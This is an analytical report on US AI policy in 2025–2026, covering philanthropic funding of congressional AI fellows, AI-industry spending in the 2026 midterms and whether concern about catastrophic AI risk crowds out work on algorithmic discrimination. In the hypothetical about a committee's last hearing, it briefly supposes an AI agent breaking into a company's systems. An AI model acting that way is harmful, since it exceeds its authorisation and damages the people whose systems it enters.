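Civil rights lawyers need no special AI programme, because agencies hire them to enforce discrimination law in general. They can also take their expertise from one employer to another. Charlotte Burrows chaired the EEOC and has since written about hiring software in *Our Tech, Our Future*, a collection by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues written for the Leadership Conference's technology centre. But a young lawyer who wants to bring disparate-impact cases against software vendors can no longer do so at the EEOC, and would have to work for a state agency or a private organisation.

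Safety institutes compete with AI companies for technical staff. Britain exempted its institute from the usual civil service pay limits, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. The American centre recruits on a much smaller budget.

Congress once employed its own experts at the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports in 23 years. The office cost $22 million a year when Congress closed it in the 1990s. The Government Accountability Office now has a newer team of more than 100 staff, but the congressional scholar Kevin Kosar thinks it doesn't fully replace the old office. He generally approves of private fellowships but asks why Congress relies on them for expertise when it "can just hire it itself".

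### The dispute over Horizon

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Each of then Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

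Open Philanthropy also funded think tanks. In spring 2023 it gave RAND, which advises the government on security, $15.5 million for work on AI and biosecurity. It had given CSET, the Georgetown centre behind the AGORA archive, $97 million since 2019. A RAND researcher shared a plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff and asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he made that request because the plan wasn't final.

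Critics feared that bias, misinformation and privacy would get less attention. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, called the network's focus "almost like a caricature" of reality. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of Open Philanthropy's programme officers sat on Anthropic's board.

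Horizon replied that it pursued no policy goals, didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk and didn't steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. It also said its grant to OpenAI was for safety work and gave it no shares. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. His promise addresses the charge of personal greed, but his philanthropy would still have more to spend if Anthropic did well.

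The most awkward evidence for Horizon was a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also said there that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Applicants could easily have inferred that sharing its interest would help them, even though it was not a requirement.

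Politico gives much less evidence about what the fellows did. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology, and the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on a law about computer chips and science. Politico did not identify any clause that a fellow had written at a funder's request. It had found several of the fellows on Horizon's own website, although Fortune (2023) summed up its report as an account of covert influence. A visitor to the office could less easily see who paid the fellows' salaries, and a disclosure rule could fix that.

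Horizon kept growing despite the controversy. Politico's follow-up, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, quoted a critic who called the funding for AI fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". Conservatives later took up the complaint, and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated Stretton's charge. In October 2026 The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* accused groups linked to effective altruism of exploiting the Hugging Face breach and Jacob Coxon's resignation. The student paper traced many shared funders and former employers, but such ties are easy to find in a field this small and don't show that anyone coordinated the response.

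### Did the money come before the worry?

The money could be connected to officials' priorities in three ways, and each implies a different order of events. If funders change what staff believe, fellows should become more worried after they take the money, and offices that host them should start working on catastrophic risk earlier than similar offices. If funders pick people who already believe in the danger, fellows should be worried before they take the money, and their views should change little afterwards. If funding follows public events, it should jump after ChatGPT's release or the Hugging Face breach.

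Open Philanthropy made its early grants before the public events, and it worried about AI disasters well before it had a bill to promote. It gave CSET $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and started Horizon in the year ChatGPT came out. Before ChatGPT, it wrote in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that it worried about worst cases such as AI contributing to an accidental nuclear war, but was unsure whether tighter regulation would make such disasters less likely.

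The recent growth looks more like a response to events. Coefficient Giving attributes it partly to rapid technical progress and AI companies' soaring revenue, and partly to expected new donors. The Hugging Face breach can't explain why Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled in 2025, because the breach happened a year later. It might have contributed to the $352 million in August 2026, since Coefficient Giving can now move fast and approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

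Judging by the 2022 document, some fellows were probably already worried about AI when they arrived. Fellows interviewed by Founders Pledge said Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service, but this doesn't show that it changed their views on AI. A programme that finds worried experts and places them in the Senate could have a large effect even if it changes nobody's views.

The events of 2024 are evidence against the idea that this money convinced Congress of the danger. Horizon fellows had been in important offices for more than a year, yet Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte sounded less convinced of it than before. IBM and its allies were lobbying on the other side at the time, so the fellows may have prevented a larger shift. Still, both men introduced their bills only after models had improved.

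Donors probably had more influence on the content of the bills. They had often funded the research behind the FRONTIER Act's provisions on loss of control, so the ideas were available when members of Congress wanted to act.

Grants explain even less about the federal retreat on discrimination, which came while foundations were preparing to spend more on AI's effects on society.

AAAS could help test whether fellows change an office's priorities. Wagstaff says AAAS had 36 congressional fellows for about 90 openings, so many offices that wanted a fellow didn't get one. Researchers could compare the bills those offices introduced over the next two years with the bills introduced by offices that got a fellow. The comparison would be imperfect because fellows and offices choose each other, but it would be much better than counting salaries.

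### AI money in the 2026 elections

Election spending was far greater than the cost of the fellowships. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums), started in August 2025. Its donors included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted a single, light-touch national framework for AI, but its advertisements dealt with the economy and immigration and might not mention AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

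AI safety advocates answered with Public First, which favours stricter rules. Anthropic pledged $20 million in February 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has given millions to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that the money isn't spent on elections.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier safety law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary. Sledge found that they spent $50.7 million across all the primaries, $21.3 million of it on Bores's race. Bores lost, but the fight also hurt the winning side, because OpenAI employees objected and Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million.

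Over the whole campaign, Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats, so these results don't show that the industry's money worked better. Shortly before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

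Campaign spending didn't reliably win candidates' agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do more harm than good, which gave candidates a strong reason to go against donors on AI.

These totals leave out lobbying and the $65 million that Meta planned to spend on state elections, as reported by Politico. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined $6 million, according to Transformer. Those figures cover every issue the companies lobbied on, so they don't show how much was spent on hiring software or frontier models.

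### Which rules companies support

Industry capture means rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. Raji made this charge about frontier safety in 2023, arguing that only a few companies could afford to comply with a licensing system. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies and help smaller rivals, which build less dangerous systems.

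Who is right depends on how a law defines whom it covers. Requiring a licence for anyone working on advanced AI would hurt newcomers most. The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers, so a start-up would not face them.

The companies disagree with each other, which makes a simple story of capture less convincing. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to license advanced AI, while an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark, said licensing looked like "picking winners". By 2026 Brockman was funding a campaign against the legislator who wrote a frontier safety law, and Amodei was funding the other side. Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules, or it may expect them to hurt its rivals more, and its donations fit both motives. Support for a rule that clearly hurt Anthropic more than its rivals would be better evidence of sincerity.

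Industry has mostly resisted discrimination rules, as in xAI's suit against Colorado's 2024 act. But some businesses gain from these rules, such as auditing firms, which get customers from any law that requires audits.

The Nation's *How Congress Is Cashing In on the AI Boom* (2026) reports that at least 106 members of Congress or their immediate families hold AI-related investments worth between $82.8 million and $325 million in total. At least 44 of those members sit on committees that deal with subjects such as AI safety, consumer protection and chips. Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, reports household holdings of at least $8.5 million. Truthout adds that Leading the Future endorsed him although he had no primary opponent. This doesn't show that anyone changed a vote, and many ordinary portfolios include shares in Nvidia or Alphabet. But an investor worried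 about the share price could dislike an expensive discrimination rule as much as an expensive safety rule.

Relying on companies for information may matter more than holding shares in them. National security professionals surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology complained that policymakers relied on "industry voices" and could not evaluate AI independently. An aide without a technical adviser has to take a developer's word about a pathogen test, or a vendor's word about a hiring score.

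AI safety funding has also helped the agenda on everyday algorithmic harm. For example, Public First helped elect Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination.

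## Whether attention to catastrophe reduces attention to present harm

Many people who work on everyday algorithmic harm believe that warnings about catastrophe take attention, money and legislative time away from it. This distraction argument doesn't require bad faith, because front-page space, foundation budgets and legislative sessions are all limited. Human extinction makes a more dramatic story than a wrongly denied benefit, and the people warning about it include Nobel laureates and the heads of large companies. AI companies may also prefer politicians to debate future systems, because rules for those systems cost them little today.

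A 2023 *Nature* editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", argued that attention to catastrophe reduces attention to present harm. *Big bang, low bar* replies to that editorial. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, though it didn't rule out catastrophe.

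Calling attention to catastrophic risk a distraction assumes that the risk deserves attention less than present harms do. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction could agree that news coverage of extinction has displaced coverage of bias, and approve of the change. People who disagree about how likely extinction is can still investigate whether that displacement has happened.

Häggström contrasts a fixed pool of attention, in which one field gains only what the other loses, with a pool that grows as more people realise that AI matters. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about harm from AI, 80 on present harm and 20 on catastrophe, and an alarming open letter raises the number on catastrophe to 60. If the pool is fixed, only 40 articles on present harm remain. If the letter also draws in new reporters and the total rises to 150, articles on present harm increase from 80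 to 90, although their share falls from 80% to 60%. In that case, critics of the attention to catastrophe would be right about the share, and their opponents would be right about the number.

Warnings about catastrophe could distract the public, funders or governments from present harms, and each possibility needs its own test. An experiment can show whether people who read about extinction from AI care less about algorithmic bias. Researchers would also need to estimate what funders would otherwise have paid for and what each new law or government hearing replaced.

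### What the public worries about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

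Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table gives the change in average rating among people who had read about existential risk. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
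| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously but didn't consistently make them take present harm less seriously. Participants still thought that AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They expected the two to have about the same impact if they happened.

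The drop of 0.42 points in the second study is the best support here for the distraction argument. After the correction, its p-value was 0.051, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and the larger third study found no significant change. But the third study had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect in Britain.

Ratings also let people give every harm a high score. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings, which force a choice, but their article bases its conclusion on the ratings. The control group read nothing, so comparisons with it don't show what happens when a story about extinction replaces one about bias, which is how a front page would distract readers. In AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes put the claim more cautiously than the article's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks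 was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

In a second experiment, which Häggström cites, people asked first about AI safety gave more support to policy on AI bias. Friedrich's preprint, *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals*, describes the experiment as part of a four-week student project for an AI governance course in late 2023.

Friedrich surveyed 82 people, including students, and varied which topic came first. People asked about AI safety first were more supportive of policy on bias, but asking about bias first didn't significantly change support for policy on AI safety. With about 40 people in each group, the result could easily be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that someone who has just endorsed rules against rogue AI may also endorse rules against biased AI to be consistent.

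Warnings about extinction may not even attract much attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns built on them had not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and don't see how the danger relates to their own lives. The paper predates the alarm of autumn 2026.

### Searches, papers and grants

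In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction argument into premises and find most of them unsupported. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute. They note that Google searches related to AI ethics held steady or grew after the warnings of 2023, and that AI ethics organisations kept getting grants. In August 2023, for example, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

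Häggström, whose sympathies are mostly with AI safety, thinks that the data point quite clearly to a net gain for AI ethics that year but that they can't establish the cause. He and Swoboda and colleagues rely on the same analysis, so neither source independently confirms the other. ChatGPT had just increased interest in everything to do with AI, and interest in bias might have grown even faster without the warnings about extinction. Foundations can also take months to approve a grant, so some of the 2023 awards may reflect decisions made before those warnings.

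Later figures also suggest that total research and funding are growing. Safety papers multiplied at the main AI conferences, while ethics papers kept their share of a growing total. In 2025 Coefficient Giving doubled its commitments to AI safety, and other foundations launched Humanity AI. Otherwise, Coefficient Giving would probably have spent that money on its other causes, such as biosecurity, rather than on lawsuits over tenant scores.

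Even so, everyday harm probably gets a smaller share of attention than it once did, as in the newspaper example. That matters when the two fields compete for something fixed, such as a half-hour meeting with a senator's technology aide.

### A committee with one hearing left

Suppose a committee has time for one more AI hearing before an election, and its members rate their concern about discrimination at 8 out of 10. Then an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, and the chair gives the hearing to frontier models. Every member might still rate discrimination at 8, so a survey would show no distraction, but a witness who lost a job to a biased hiring tool would never testify. The hearing could also have the opposite effect, by interesting members in AI so much that the committee schedules three more.

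The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the idea that attention to catastrophe distracts individuals from present harm, but leaves open how it affects institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

Swoboda and colleagues also tried to test whether attention to catastrophic risk leads to fewer laws on present harm. They noted that Biden's executive order covered bias and job losses, and that Governor Newsom had signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. Within a year, Trump had revoked the order and Newsom had signed SB 53, another bill on catastrophic risk. The examples were also weak evidence from the start, because legislators might have passed more laws on present harm if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the two agendas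 can involve some trade-offs.

The clearest signs of crowding out come from the government safety institutes, which have limited staff. The British institute dropped its work on bias, and NIST turned its planned working group on society into one on safety and security. But governments created these institutes because they were worried about frontier models, and without that worry there might have been no institute to study bias.

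By the autumn of 2026, catastrophic risk and everyday harm had barely begun to compete for time in Congress. The House committee handling the FRONTIER Act also writes consumer protection law, so a hearing on the act could delay a bill on everyday harm. Saxena reported that the act's sponsor hoped for a hearing in November.

### Which came first

Concern about catastrophe does not appear to have caused the federal retreat on discrimination, because the retreat came first. In April 2025, President Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. According to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, the White House spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and changed course only after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026. Until then, it had dealt with frontier safety mainly by trying to override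 state laws on the subject, which suggests that it opposed efforts against both kinds of harm rather than neglecting one to address the other.

Party politics fits the federal sequence much better. Trump's stated objection to disparate impact had nothing to do with advanced AI.

The states are a harder case, because Democrats controlled Colorado's legislature when it narrowed its own law. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, tracked 210 bills from 2025 that could affect private companies. Automated decisions and other high-risk uses accounted for 11.7% of them and employment for 9.6%, compared with 2.9% for frontier models and 5.4% for AI safety. Legislatures therefore had many bills on everyday harm to consider, yet no state enacted a new stand-alone law on high-risk systems that year. Gluck and colleagues say the opposition came from industry and free-market advocates,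 who warned that broad laws would stifle innovation and make the United States less competitive.

Babwah Brennen (2026) describes a "near total collapse of broad algorithmic discrimination protection" in the states in 2026, in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. Frontier safety laws did not replace that protection. By 1 July states had enacted 109 AI laws, including 14 on companion chatbots and at least six on health insurers' use of AI, but only Illinois was close to enacting a full frontier safety law. Any laws that replaced the discrimination bills were mostly other rules on present harm.

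Federal pressure may have encouraged this shift. Trump's December 2025 order said that the federal government should leave state laws on child safety and data centres alone, and state legislators were active on both subjects in the following months. But Babwah Brennen found that the states that held back followed no simple pattern, either by party or by how much federal broadband money they stood to lose.

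Connecticut shows that a legislature can address both catastrophic risk and present harm in a small way. In 2025 its Senate cut a broad bill on high-risk AI down to little more than transparency rules, and even that version failed. In 2026 the state protected whistleblowers at frontier developers and barred employers from blaming AI for discrimination.

### Frontier safety as a bargaining chip

A bill on frontier AI can also harm work on discrimination without diverting attention from it, if the bill's supporters give up state powers to get it passed. The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

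Civil rights and consumer groups immediately objected to the draft. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights said that "leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable" (Route Fifty, *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*, 2026). J.B. Branch of Public Citizen complained that the draft did nothing about algorithmic discrimination while taking tools away from the states (Gizmodo, *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward*). More than 200 state lawmakers from both parties signed a letter against any preemption of state AI laws.

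Supporters could reply that the draft left general civil rights statutes and state rules on the use of AI in place. ARI's *One Pager GAAIA and Pre Deployment AI Law Preemption* (2026), which opposes the draft, argues that discrimination often can't be proved without records that only developers control. That is overstated, since New York's auditors can find a disparity without such records. But a plaintiff who has to propose a less discriminatory alternative needs to know how the tool works. One of the laws the draft would have blocked requires developers in California to publish summaries of their training data.

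Efforts to override state AI laws predate the draft. In 2025 a group of Republican senators proposed a moratorium on those laws without frontier safety rules attached, and the Senate rejected it. With the draft, supporters of preemption could offer such rules in return. Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption clause made it harmful on balance. If a similar bargain passes, concern about catastrophe will have helped weaken state protections against discrimination, even if legislators care as much about bias as before.
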